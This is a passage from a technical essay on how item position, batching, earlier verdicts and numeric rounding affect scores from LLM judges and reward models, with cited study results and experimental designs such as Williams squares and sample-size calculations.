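Position can matter even when the prompt contains only one item, if the judge scores it on several criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges score 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four, each from 1 to 5. They kept the text the same and rotated the list of criteria forwards and backwards, so that each criterion appeared in each position equally often.

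For each judge and criterion, they then tested whether the same text consistently scored higher in some places than in others. It did in 58 of 60 tests, while chance alone would produce about three significant results. The average gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring places ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and data set. The largest gap for any criterion was 0.80 points, when Qwen3.5-9B graded the summaries.

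These gaps are somewhat inflated, since the highest of several noisy averages always exceeds the lowest, even if position has no effect. The significance tests don't have this problem. The design also can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the number of scores already given, because a criterion in fourth position always comes after three other scores for the same text.

Averaging scores over balanced orders of the criteria, rather than over repeats of one fixed order, significantly improved their correlation with human ratings in six of 12 combinations of judge and data set, with the same number of runs. The largest improvement was from 0.20 to 0.29, for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories. Random orders did about as well, with correlations within 0.02 of those for balanced orders, so a developer can get most of the benefit by shuffling the criteria.

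Scores for several criteria can also influence one another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that sub-scores from a single call reflected a common impression of the essay, which psychologists call a halo effect. Asking for each score in a separate call halved the effect.

Grading each item in a fresh call does not remove the effect of criterion order. But if every call lists the criteria in the same order, that effect will not make scores appear to drift along the queue.

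### What a judge gains from seeing other items

Batching could still be worthwhile if the other items help the judge. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro grade search results from 0 to 3, either one passage at a time or in batches. They ranked the passages by score and measured the quality of the top ten, where 100% means a perfect ranking. The figures below are for GPT-4o on a legal search task with 90 passages per query.

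| How GPT-4o graded the passages | One score per passage | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.9% | 46.8% |
| Batches of 30, always the same | 43.6% | 47.1% |
| Same batches, reshuffled each time | 40.4% | 50.6% |
| New random batches each time | 43.8% | 51.3% |

When each passage was scored once, batching did not help. With 15 scores per passage, repeating the batch in the same order was barely better than grading one passage at a time, but shuffling the order gave a clear improvement. This suggests that much of the gain came from averaging. Each order pushes scores up or down differently, so averaging over many shuffles cancels some of the error. Repeated calls with a single passage don't vary in this way.

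Batching did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 3 ranked the same legal passages better when it scored them one at a time, even with 15 scores per passage (43.5%, compared with 41.3% for new random batches).

Some of Xie and Alanwar's results are better evidence that neighbouring items themselves can help. Batching made four models with 14–32 billion parameters better at ranking harmful comments above harmless ones, and the improvement was clear for three of them. These models gave many comments the same level when grading them one at a time, and batching spread the scores out. But 8–15% of their decisions on these comments changed from one random set of batches to another.

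*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on sorting texts by topic, with five batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. One text per call was not the most accurate choice in more than half of the prompt configurations. This is weaker evidence for batching than it sounds, because if batch size made no difference, each size would be the most accurate in about a fifth of configurations, and a larger batch size would therefore beat one text per call in about 80%.

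### Long batches in random order

There is little evidence on long batches, especially from experiments that randomise the order. In one of the more informative tests, Korikov and colleagues had three models grade 90 passages in a single prompt, using 15 random orders per query. They then compared the average scores of relevant and irrelevant passages at each position. The longest prompts contained about 24,000 words of passages, well within the models' context limits.

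In batches of 30, relevant passages scored higher than irrelevant ones throughout. In batches of 90, the difference almost disappeared towards the end. GPT-4o also performed poorly in the middle of the list, a known weakness of language models with long inputs. The order was random, so late passages were not inherently harder to judge than early ones.

The judge's scores lost their connection with quality, which is different from the fixed shift at each place that the equation at the start describes. Suppose relevant passages average 2.5 and irrelevant ones 0.5 early in the list, while both average 1.5 at the end. If half the passages are relevant, the overall average is 1.5 at both ends, and a plot of average scores would look flat. Adding points to late scores could not restore the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages.

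The number of tokens alone can't explain the decline within a batch, because the judge already had all 90 passages in its context when it gave the first score. The reply format might contribute. The judge had to reply with a list of 90 numbers, with no labels to show which passage each belonged to. If it skipped one passage, it would give every later passage its neighbour's score, and such slips would become more likely further down the list. Asking for the passage number beside each score would test this.

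The order of the passages could hide GPT-4o's trouble with later ones. When it gave each of the 90 passages a score in a single batch, its ranking quality was 43.5% with the passages in the search engine's original order but 29.0% after shuffling. The search engine put its most promising passages first, where GPT-4o could still tell good passages from bad ones.

That original order also produced a pattern like the parole plot. When the researchers split the list into three batches without shuffling, scores could peak at the start of each batch and then drop. Grading the same passages one at a time, a comparison missing from the parole dispute, shows that batching caused the peaks. They could come from a first-item effect or from contrast with the better passages at the front of each batch.

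All three models are now old. Newer ones may do better, at least with short items. In Pipal and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, even with 1,000 tweets in a prompt. The Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points at that size, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27–36 points in the largest batches, and many of their replies were unreadable.

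Those figures average over the whole batch, so they don't show whether the errors were concentrated near the end. The study used a single shuffle, and for some variables the largest batches involved only one or two calls. The researchers' public data package includes accuracy by position, which would show whether these newer models also lose accuracy late in the list. Results from batches of tweets are weak evidence of how a judge would handle a long report or a whole code repository. None of these experiments varied the length of the items while keeping their number and quality the same.

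## Whether reward models drift

The effects in the last two sections depend on other text in the judge's context. A standard reward model scoring a standalone response has no such text, because it takes one prompt and one response, returns one number, and carries nothing over to the next calculation.

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used two small layers for this. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the prediction at a solution's final token as the solution's overall score, because the model has not processed the whole text before that point.

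When a reward model scores each response separately, as when a judge grades each one in a fresh call, a response's place in the queue can't affect its score, so the position and carry-over terms in the equation at the start are zero. If the scores still fall along the queue, the likely causes are how the responses were ordered, selective dropout or a change of model. Order can still matter if the scored text itself contains a sequence, or if the server's rounding varies.

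### Requests that share a server

Servers save time by processing several requests in parallel. This is also called batching, but the requests don't share a context. Requests processed together can still change one another's scores slightly, because computers round as they add, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions.

*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) compares reward scores for texts processed one at a time and in groups of eight. The scores were identical to the last bit on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU.

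Those tests used 32-bit numbers. Many large models run in a coarser 16-bit format called bf16, where the differences can be much larger. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a bf16 test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. Processing eight multiple-choice questions together instead of one at a time changed the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. Only five or six of 225 answers changed, depending on the method.

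Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested 180 text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. Like reward models, these classifiers produce their output in a single pass. At full precision, changing the number of texts processed together changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16, it moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Reordering the other texts or replacing them with texts padded to the same length had no effect at either precision. In one 8-bit format, which sets its rounding scale from the whole group, replacing the other texts changed up to about 3.7% of labels for the most sensitive type of classifier.

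Rounding differences mostly look like noise, but they can correlate with position. If a program scores 1,000 responses in groups of 64, the last 40 run in a smaller group, which can change how their scores are rounded. Batch-invariant software prevents these differences by adding numbers in the same order whatever the group size. It made Kasa and colleagues' results identical to the last bit, but large groups took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) also measured a substantial slowdown and suggests that this is why developers mostly keep such software for debugging and verification.

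### Replies late in a conversation

When a reward model scores the fortieth reply in a chat, its prompt includes the previous 39 exchanges, so the reply's position can affect its score through that earlier text.

Lower scores on later turns may also be correct, because the replies themselves can get worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on six tasks in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* and found that performance dropped by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. In *TurnWise* (2026), models' win rates fell over successive turns even though a strong model had written the earlier replies. Training on multi-turn conversations flattened the decline, so at least part of it came from the replies rather than the grading.

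The usual training method gives another reason for caution. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, where people preferred response *a* to response *b*. The training minimises

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

where *r* is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, and that amount can differ from prompt to prompt. The training therefore doesn't force scores at turn 40 onto the same scale as scores at turn 1. This is harmless when a program picks the best of several replies to one prompt, but it matters when someone plots scores across turns or applies one pass mark to all of them.

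Benchmarks based on choosing the better of two responses can't detect such a shift either, because it cancels out in the comparison, but they can detect a loss of accuracy. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, the best model was nearly always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four fell below 50%.

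Tang and colleagues compare this with random choice, but the worst results fall below chance. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on long reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens, where guessing would score 50%. They also report that models often ignored the required reply format when inputs were long. Some of the errors may therefore be unusable replies, which can't happen with a reward model that returns a number.

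Restricting a model's output doesn't make a long input easier for it to use. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model with a constrained set of outputs, and its accuracy still fell as the context grew. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compared how well GPT-4o and a Skywork reward model that outputs a single number found errors in long responses. The reward model's accuracy depended less on length than GPT-4o's, but it detected errors better near the end of a response than earlier.

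A more direct test would be to score the same final question and reply after 0, 10 and 50 irrelevant turns. It should include both a good and a poor reply, because a shift in scores and a loss of discrimination have different consequences. Suppose the two replies score 3.0 and 1.0 with no earlier turns. The table gives invented results after 50 turns.

| Good reply | Poor reply | Interpretation |
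|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | These turns had no effect |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | Scores shifted, but the difference between the replies is intact |
| 2.2 | 1.8 | The model separates good replies from poor ones less well |

Since the final exchange never changes, a difference in its score must come from the added turns. To tell whether their number or their total length matters, the experimenter also needs to compare ten long turns with 50 short ones of the same total length. An abrupt change of subject might affect the score too, so the added turns should cover several topics. The experimenter also needs to check that the software hasn't cut off part of the input.

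Even a clear result would not prove that late scores are wrong in real conversations, where earlier turns are often relevant. For example, a reply that repeats an answer from turn 3 may deserve a lower score. Conversely, a model that ignores irrelevant turns might still misjudge a reply that depends on turn 3.

Temkit's factual-question control tested two judges in a similar way. There is almost no direct evidence on whether scores from single-number reward models shift late in a conversation, because the benchmarks above measure accuracy instead.

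### Steps of one solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as each line of a mathematical argument. Lightman and colleagues run the model once over the whole solution and take a prediction at the end of each step as its score. These scores are never added to the text the model reads, so a carry-over effect on step 7 can come from the text of steps 1–6 but not from their scores.

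Process reward models score each step of a solution. Multiplying these scores gives an estimate of the chance that the whole solution is correct. The product falls as solutions get longer, even if the model's scoring doesn't drift. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 after ten steps and 0.55 after 30.

Individual step scores may also fall legitimately, because an early mistake can make every step that depends on it wrong. This decline can be missing from human labels. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels for the PRM800K data set but deliberately used labels only up to the first incorrect step. Labeled late steps therefore come only from solutions with no earlier incorrect step, which is a form of selective dropout.

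Suppose half of all solutions have a 2% chance of a first mistake at each step, and the other half have a 20% chance. By step 10, 54% of solutions contain a mistake. But labelling stops at the first mistake, so only solutions with nine correct steps have a label at step 10, and 86% of those are from the more reliable half. The share of mistakes among labelled steps therefore falls from 11% at step 1 to 4.5% at step 10, even though more solutions contain a mistake by then.

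A fair test compares steps with the same correctness label at different depths. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) provides the figures for such a test on 594,690 steps from PRM800K. The grader, reported as GPT-5-mini, was a prompted judge, not a trained process reward model. It rated each step with the earlier steps in its context.

| Part of the solution | Steps that people labelled correct | Steps that the judge approved |
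|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| Second fifth | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| Third fifth | 92.3% | 82.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 91.2% | 74.1% |
| Last fifth | 92.1% | 59.9% |

These averages mix correct and incorrect steps, but they still limit what the judge's approval rate for correct steps could have been. In the first fifth, even if the judge approved every incorrect step, it approved at least (92.4 − 10.3) / 89.7, or 91.5%, of the correct ones. In the last fifth, even if all its approvals went to correct steps, it approved at most 59.9 / 92.1, or 65.0%, of them. That rate therefore fell by at least 26 percentage points.

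The judge also rated long steps more harshly, approving those of more than 200 characters about 30 points less often than people labelled them correct, compared with 7 to 10 points for shorter steps. But only 18,008 steps were that long. If all of them were in the last fifth, and length alone caused the errors, the judge's approval rate there would be about 17 points too low, but it was 32 points too low. The judge also became stricter with depth within each of six types of step, so a change in the mix of types can't explain the whole decline.

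This is strong evidence that depth, or something that comes with it, affects this judge. This inference depends on the human labels being equally reliable at every depth. The cause could be the step's position, the amount of text before it or the difficulty of checking late steps. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the judge may confuse a step's correctness with its closeness to the final answer, but they didn't test this separately.

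Trained process reward models err in different directions. According to *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM tends to place errors too late in a solution and Math-Shepherd too early. *MPBench* (2025) found that models' judgments of individual steps depended little on where the error was, and sometimes improved at later steps. *CoLD* (2025) found that process reward models scored longer steps higher than equally correct shorter ones, the reverse of the judge's tendency above. A test for depth effects should therefore compare steps of similar length.

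Zhang and colleagues found that four open process reward models gave the lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They interpret this as a shift towards grading the answer instead of the reasoning. But the final step usually contains the answer, and some of those answers were wrong, so the percentage alone doesn't show a position effect.

The test also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model complete the solution from that point several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, not whether the current step is correct.

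A reward model that predicts the chance of finishing a solution correctly should give different scores to equally correct steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake. After a correct first step, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95⁹, or 63%. After nine correct steps, it is 95%. A perfect model would therefore give higher scores to later correct steps, and an analyst who expected constant scores would mistake the rise for growing leniency.

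### Several responses in one prompt

Generative reward models can also compare or score several responses in one prompt. The responses then share a context, so the effects found in judges can appear here too. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked models to choose between a correct and an incorrect proof. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. Scoring each proof separately avoids this bias.

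Training can reduce average position bias. The generative reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) initially favoured the second response, but reinforcement learning brought the rate at which it chose the first close to 50%. This rate still varied between training batches until the researchers added a correction for position.

Some scoring rules make the scores depend on one another by design. A prompt in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) requires a ranking with no ties, so even two identical responses must get different scores. One method in *RMGAP* (2026) ranks four responses and gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. It shuffles the responses first to reduce position bias, but a mediocre response can still get 4 points among poor ones and 1 among excellent ones. The four scores always average 2.5, so a plot of group averages would stay flat even if every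 response got worse.

A single-number reward model can show a similar bias when one text contains several options. *One Bias After Another* (2026) moved the correct answer among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. Every reward model tested showed a significant position bias, with deviations from 2% to 28%. This bias comes from the order of options within one scored text and doesn't carry over to the next text.

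### Drift over training

Researchers also say that a reward model becomes unreliable during reinforcement learning, but this is not an effect of position. The reward model may stay the same while the model it trains, called the policy, starts to write different responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the original policy's responses may fit the new ones poorly. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited data from the original policy won't solve this.

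Rewards don't always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 answers from a changing policy against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward from its proposed method stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The run was short and used questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence about long runs on open-ended tasks.

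Rescoring a saved set of early responses can distinguish a change in the reward model from a change in the policy. A fixed reward model will give those responses the same scores as before, apart from rounding, even if it has become much less accurate on the policy's new responses. Some developers update the reward model during training, as in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), and the old responses' scores may then change, as they would if a new version of a judge replaced the old one partway through a run.

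## Experiments that separate position from item

A language model can grade the same essay first in one batch and twentieth in the next, with no memory of the first grading. Researchers could not repeat a prisoner's parole hearing this way with the same judge. Since the essay is unchanged, any difference between the model's two scores may come from the essay's position, the neighbouring essays, the verdicts on them or ordinary noise. Telling these causes apart takes different experiments.

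### Fresh calls beside the batch

The simplest addition to a batch run is to also grade each item in a fresh call. Subtracting an item's fresh-call score from its batch score removes the effect of its quality and leaves the sum of the position, carry-over and batch effects. If the fresh-call scores decline from the first item in the batch to the last, the items differ in quality, because an item's position in the batch can't affect its fresh-call score.

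The comparison should report changed verdicts as well as averages. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) had models decide which studies belonged in five literature reviews, one study at a time and in batches. In one review, batching raised the F2 score, an accuracy measure that penalises missed studies more than false alarms, from 0.37 to 0.46. But it moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", only 29 of them correctly. Across the whole review, batching improved 29 verdicts and worsened 85.

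The verdict from grading an item alone in a fresh call is useful for comparison, but it can be wrong. Xie and Alanwar graded items in fifteen random batches and took the majority verdict for each, which still differed from the single-item verdict for 8.4–17.8% of items. If batching only added noise around the single-item verdict, the majority vote should have removed most of the disagreement, but it removed about a fifth. In four of ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict matched the human label on the disputed items more often than the single-item verdict did.

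### A new random order for every batch

Randomizing the order removes the confound between position and item, provided each batch is shuffled separately. If a program shuffles the items once and reuses that order, the same item is always first, and adding batches won't help. With separate shuffles and complete batches, every position has the same mix of items on average, so a slope in the scores across positions must come from the judge.

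The slope still combines the effect of position with the average carry-over at that position. In the profile fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the acceptance rate falls from 91% in the first position to 42% in the second. On the log-odds scale, about two-thirds of that fall comes from losing the first-item effect, and the rest comes from following an acceptance.

Xie and Alanwar separated some of these influences by shuffling only part of the arrangement. The figures below are for Gemma-4 grading harmful comments in batches of 25.

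| What differed between two gradings of a comment | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The order of its neighbours | 7.8% |
| The order of its neighbours and its own place | 12.1% |
| Which comments were its neighbours, and their order | 10.8% |
| All three | 13.0% |

New neighbours added 0.9 points (last row compared with the second), and a new place added 2.2 (last row compared with the third). Most of the changes therefore came from rearranging the neighbours. An experimenter who varied only an item's place would miss this effect.

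Trivial prompt changes can also alter decisions, so these figures need a baseline. Across all five models, renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 4.2–8.4% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers, while new random batches changed 11–22%. On star ratings for reviews, a much easier task, new batches changed only 2.9–3.9%.

Random orders can also reveal instability that a quality score does not show. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) tested five trained versions of a model that scores search results, using ten random orders for each set of passages. The versions' ranking quality differed by at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the sets of passages that passed a fixed threshold under two different orders overlapped by an average of 0.656 for one version and 0.835 for another.

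### Drawing lots for pianists

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, a contest for young classical musicians, comes close to this design with human judges. According to its *The competition proceedings*, candidates play from the first round onwards in an order set by drawing lots. The parole hearings in dispute were not ordered by lot, and Meier and colleagues claim only that the order of prisoners had an "arbitrary component".

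In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996) found that the first musicians to appear were less likely to rank near the top, and that those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. The effect was clearest for pianists. In *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, Glejser and Heyndels (2001) studied piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and found that finalists did better if they played later in the final week or later on a given day. This is the reverse of the parole pattern, in which late cases did worse.

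The draw makes it unlikely that the best musicians just happened to play last, but it doesn't explain why playing late helps. The jury may grow more generous, or it may compare each finalist with the earlier ones. Finalists must also play a newly composed work, which the jury presumably knows better by the end of the week. Each finalist plays only once, so nobody can compare the same performance in two positions.

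Selection between rounds complicates the comparison. Suppose one draw sets the order for every round, and playing late helps in the first. Musicians who reach the final despite playing early would then be slightly stronger on average than those who played late, so the rankings in the final would understate the advantage of playing late. An experiment with a language model can avoid this problem by grading every item in every round.

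Because the draw is random, economists have also used it to study the effects of a high ranking. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the playing order in eleven consecutive piano competitions to separate the effect of a high score on a pianist's later success from the effect of talent. Meier and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their own use of the parole order, which is less clearly random.

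### Forwards, then backwards

An experimenter who can run only two batches can present the items in one order and then in reverse. In the opening section's invented example, the average scores at four positions were 7, 6.5, 6.25 and 6.125. If the items themselves caused the fall, the averages in the reversed batch would rise from 6.125 to 6.25, 6.5 and 7, whereas if the judge caused it, they would fall again.

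Reversal is therefore a good check for an order confound, but it can't separate a position effect from carry-over, because it changes both an item's position and the items that come before it. In a batch of 25, only the thirteenth item keeps its position, and the twelve items before it are all different.

Averaging the two runs doesn't generally remove a position effect either. It works if the effect changes linearly with position, because each item's shifts in the two directions then average to the same amount. But if the judge adds one point to whichever item comes first and treats the rest alike, averaging leaves the items at the two ends of the list each half a point too high and the others unchanged.

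### The Williams square

A Williams square is a more careful choice of orders. E. J. Williams described the method in 1949 in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. For four items, A to D, it needs four batches:

| Order | Neighbouring pairs, earlier item first |
|---|---|
| ABDC | AB, BD, DC |
| BCAD | BC, CA, AD |
| CDBA | CD, DB, BA |
| DACB | DA, AC, CB |

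Reading down the four places gives ABCD, BCDA, DABC and CDAB, so each item takes each place once. The right-hand column contains all twelve ordered pairs once each, so every item directly follows each of the other three once. The square also contains the reversal check, because the third order is the first reversed and the fourth is the second reversed. Wiekvoet's *Creating Williams designs with even number of products* points out this property.

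A Williams design needs as many batches as there are items if that number is even and twice as many if it is odd, so 30 items take 30 batches and 31 take 62. R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* describes a function that generates the orders.

The square above balances only which item comes immediately before another. A sometimes comes two places before B or D, but never two places before C. This could matter for a judge such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was influenced by its last three verdicts. Williams also gave larger designs that balance items further back. When the number of items *n* is a prime or a power of a prime, these designs need *n*(*n* − 1) batches, which is 12 for four items.

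Li and Ding simulated how much a Williams square helps identify the best of six items when items are ranked by number of acceptances. One item was slightly better than the other five, which were equal. The simulated judges used the coefficients fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, whose acceptance rate varies strongly with position, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rate barely changes. The table shows how often the best item ranked first in 10,000 simulated experiments.

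| Batches | Claude, random orders | Claude, Williams | Gemini, random orders | Gemini, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

For the Claude-like judge, the square raised accuracy by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points. The standard error of each gain is 0.71 points, so the smallest could be chance. For the Gemini-like judge there was no gain. (Accuracy barely rises with more batches because Li and Ding made the best item's advantage smaller each time, to keep the task equally hard.)

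In six random batches, one item may come first in three and another in none. The square removes this luck by putting every item first once. This matters more with Claude, where coming first is a large advantage and luck can decide the ranking, than with Gemini, where coming first makes little difference.

The gain shrinks in longer batches, where each item is graded first a smaller share of the time. Ordinary shuffles work about as well when a statistical model corrects for position. An experimenter who uses several Latin squares should randomly assign the items to the letters for each square, because otherwise the same few orders keep recurring.

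### The same item at set places

To test particular positions, an experimenter can place the same item at each of them in different batches. For example, a borderline essay might appear second in some batches, tenth in others and twentieth in the rest, among randomly chosen neighbours. Because the essay is always the same, differences in essay quality can't affect the comparison. Borderline items are the most useful because their verdicts change most easily. The results may not hold for other items, so the experiment should be repeated with several essays.

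It is safer to put only one copy of the essay in each batch, because a judge that sees it twice may recognise it and repeat its earlier score, which would hide any effect of position. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed two judges 102 pairs of identical answers under two sets of instructions, and both judges declared a tie every time. Those copies were side by side, which made them easier to match than two copies eighteen places apart, but using one copy per batch is an easy way to avoid the risk.

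The choice of places also affects any average over them. Xie and Alanwar kept test items at places 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25 of a 25-item list. Verdicts at place 1 were unusually stable, and a simple average gave that place a fifth of the weight, though it holds only one item in 25. This inflated their estimate of how much an item's neighbours matter. When they weighted the places correctly, the share of the difference between batches that they attributed to neighbours at a fixed place fell to an average of 22%. The estimate was clearly above zero in only four of ten combinations of model and task.

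### Clearing the context at random points

An item in a long queue has a position in the whole run and a position in the judge's current context, counted from when the context was last empty. If a program always clears the context after 20 items, the position in the run determines the position in the context. If the program instead clears the context with a one-in-ten chance before each item, item 300 may be the first in its context or the fifteenth.

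If scores fall within each context and recover after every reset, the cause is probably something in the context. A decline that continues across resets suggests an effect of the queue's order or a change of model during the run. Breaks in parole hearings provide weaker support for this inference because the judges chose when to take them.

The program has to choose the reset points without looking at the items. If it resets whenever the next item is too long to fit, it recreates the selective dropout described earlier. The experimenter also has to look beyond the first item after a reset. With a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, that item's chance of acceptance jumps because of the first-item effect, even if no effect had built up before the reset. Since a reset removes the items, the verdicts and the tokens together, it can't show which of them mattered.

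### Writing the earlier verdict

None of the designs so far isolates the effect of an earlier verdict. Randomizing the order makes the previous item random, but the previous verdict still depends on the judge, which accepts more often when the item is good or when it is grading a batch leniently. A comparison of verdicts after acceptances with verdicts after rejections is therefore confounded by the quality of the previous item and the judge's leniency in that batch. A Williams square has the same limitation.

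To isolate the verdict, the experimenter has to write it into the history, choosing "accept" or "reject" by lot while keeping the previous item the same. Earlier, an invented example had a good proposal lower the next one's log-odds of acceptance by 0.9 and the word "accept" raise them by 0.4. If the next proposal has an even chance after a poor, rejected one, its chances in the four possible cases are:

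| Previous proposal | "Reject" in the history | "Accept" in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 60% |
| Good | 29% | 38% |

Without intervention, a judge produces mostly the top-left and bottom-right cases. Comparing those two suggests that an acceptance lowers the next proposal's chances by 12 points, but reading across either row shows that the word "accept" raises those chances by 9 or 10 points. Temkit's prewritten verdicts were always correct, so they covered only the same two cases.

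In open models, Xie and Alanwar could replace the earlier verdicts without changing the items' texts. Using verdicts from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions on harmful comments and short answers. Using the other batch's texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%. Replacing both changed 9–22%, and in seven of ten combinations of model and task it changed fewer decisions than either swap alone. A mismatch between verdicts and texts seems to change decisions by itself, and it often left the judge less certain.

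This is a problem for the table's other two corners, where a good proposal is rejected or a poor one accepted. Using borderline items in the history would help, because either verdict is plausible for them. The written verdicts should also match the judge's usual format, though with a reasoning model they would still lack the hidden reasoning that normally comes before a verdict.

Reversing the question can also separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for rejection. Temkit asked two small models "Should this code be rejected?" in place of "Is this code production-ready?", so that "no" now meant approval. If the models preferred the word "no", a mostly "no" history should still have had a larger effect than a mostly "yes" one, keeping the ratio of the two effects above 1. If they preferred rejection, the ratio should have fallen below 1. The ratio was 1.41 with the original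 question and 1.12 with the reversed one on GPT-4.1 Nano, and 1.11 and 0.98 on Llama 3.2 3B. But with only 21 test items, none of the four ratios differed clearly from 1, so the experiment could not distinguish the two preferences.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of items, and an experimenter wants to detect a change of five percentage points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size (the power of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With separate, independent ratings in each arm of the experiment, the number needed per arm is

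*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and false-alarm rate. A rise from 70% to 75% needs about 1,250 ratings per arm and a fall to 65% about 1,375, so 1,300 is a reasonable figure. Detecting a change half as large would take about four times as many.

Using the same items in both arms lowers the number, because an item's quality then affects both arms equally. What matters is how often the two verdicts on an item differ. Suppose 10% of items change from "reject" to "accept" and 5% change the other way, a net gain of five points. The requirement is then

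7.85 × (0.15 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 460 items

with each item graded once in each arm. If the verdicts changed more often, the saving would be smaller.

Clustering increases the number of ratings needed. Ratings in the same batch share its strictness, and ratings of the same item share its quirks, so each adds less information than an independent rating would. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of ratings in a cluster and *r* is the correlation between them. Temkit's main experiment produced 8,387 bias scores from only 63 items, about 133 per item. With a correlation of 0.066, the multiplier is 9.7, and he estimates that his scores carry as much information as about 870 independent ones.

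When each batch is assigned entirely to one arm, even a weak correlation between ratings in the same batch increases the number of ratings needed. With 30 ratings per batch and a correlation of 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of 2.45, from 1,300 ratings per arm to nearly 3,200, or 107 batches. When every batch contains both arms, as in a comparison of early and late positions, the batch's strictness affects both and largely cancels out.

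Comparisons involving the first position require many batches because each batch has only one first item. If 70% of items are accepted and the ratings are independent, Li and Ding's 200 batches are enough to detect a first-item effect of about nine percentage points.

The analysis must also account for these clusters. When the orders are random and independent, the unit to resample is the batch. Li and Ding warn that Williams squares must be resampled whole, because resampling their batches one by one destroys the balance. With 30 items, each square takes 30 batches, so 210 batches would supply only seven squares, too few for resampling to give a reliable margin of error.

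### What the tokens buy

Suppose the instructions and marking criteria take 1,500 tokens, and there are 30 items of 500 tokens each. Grading one item in a fresh call uses 2,000 input tokens, so grading every item once this way uses 60,000. A single batch of all 30 items uses 1,500 + 15,000, or 16,500, and four shuffled batches use 66,000. These figures leave out the judge's replies and any discount for caching.

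| Run | Input tokens | Verdicts per item | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh calls | 60,000 | 1 | Verdicts that place and neighbours can't affect |
| One batch | 16,500 | 1 | Cheap verdicts, with no way to separate place from quality |
| Four shuffled batches | 66,000 | 4 | An average over four orders, and a count of verdicts that depend on the order |

The first and last options cost nearly the same. Fresh calls are the better choice for someone who only needs grades that don't depend on order. Four shuffles make sense if the task involves comparing the items with one another, or if the aim is to measure how unstable the judge is.

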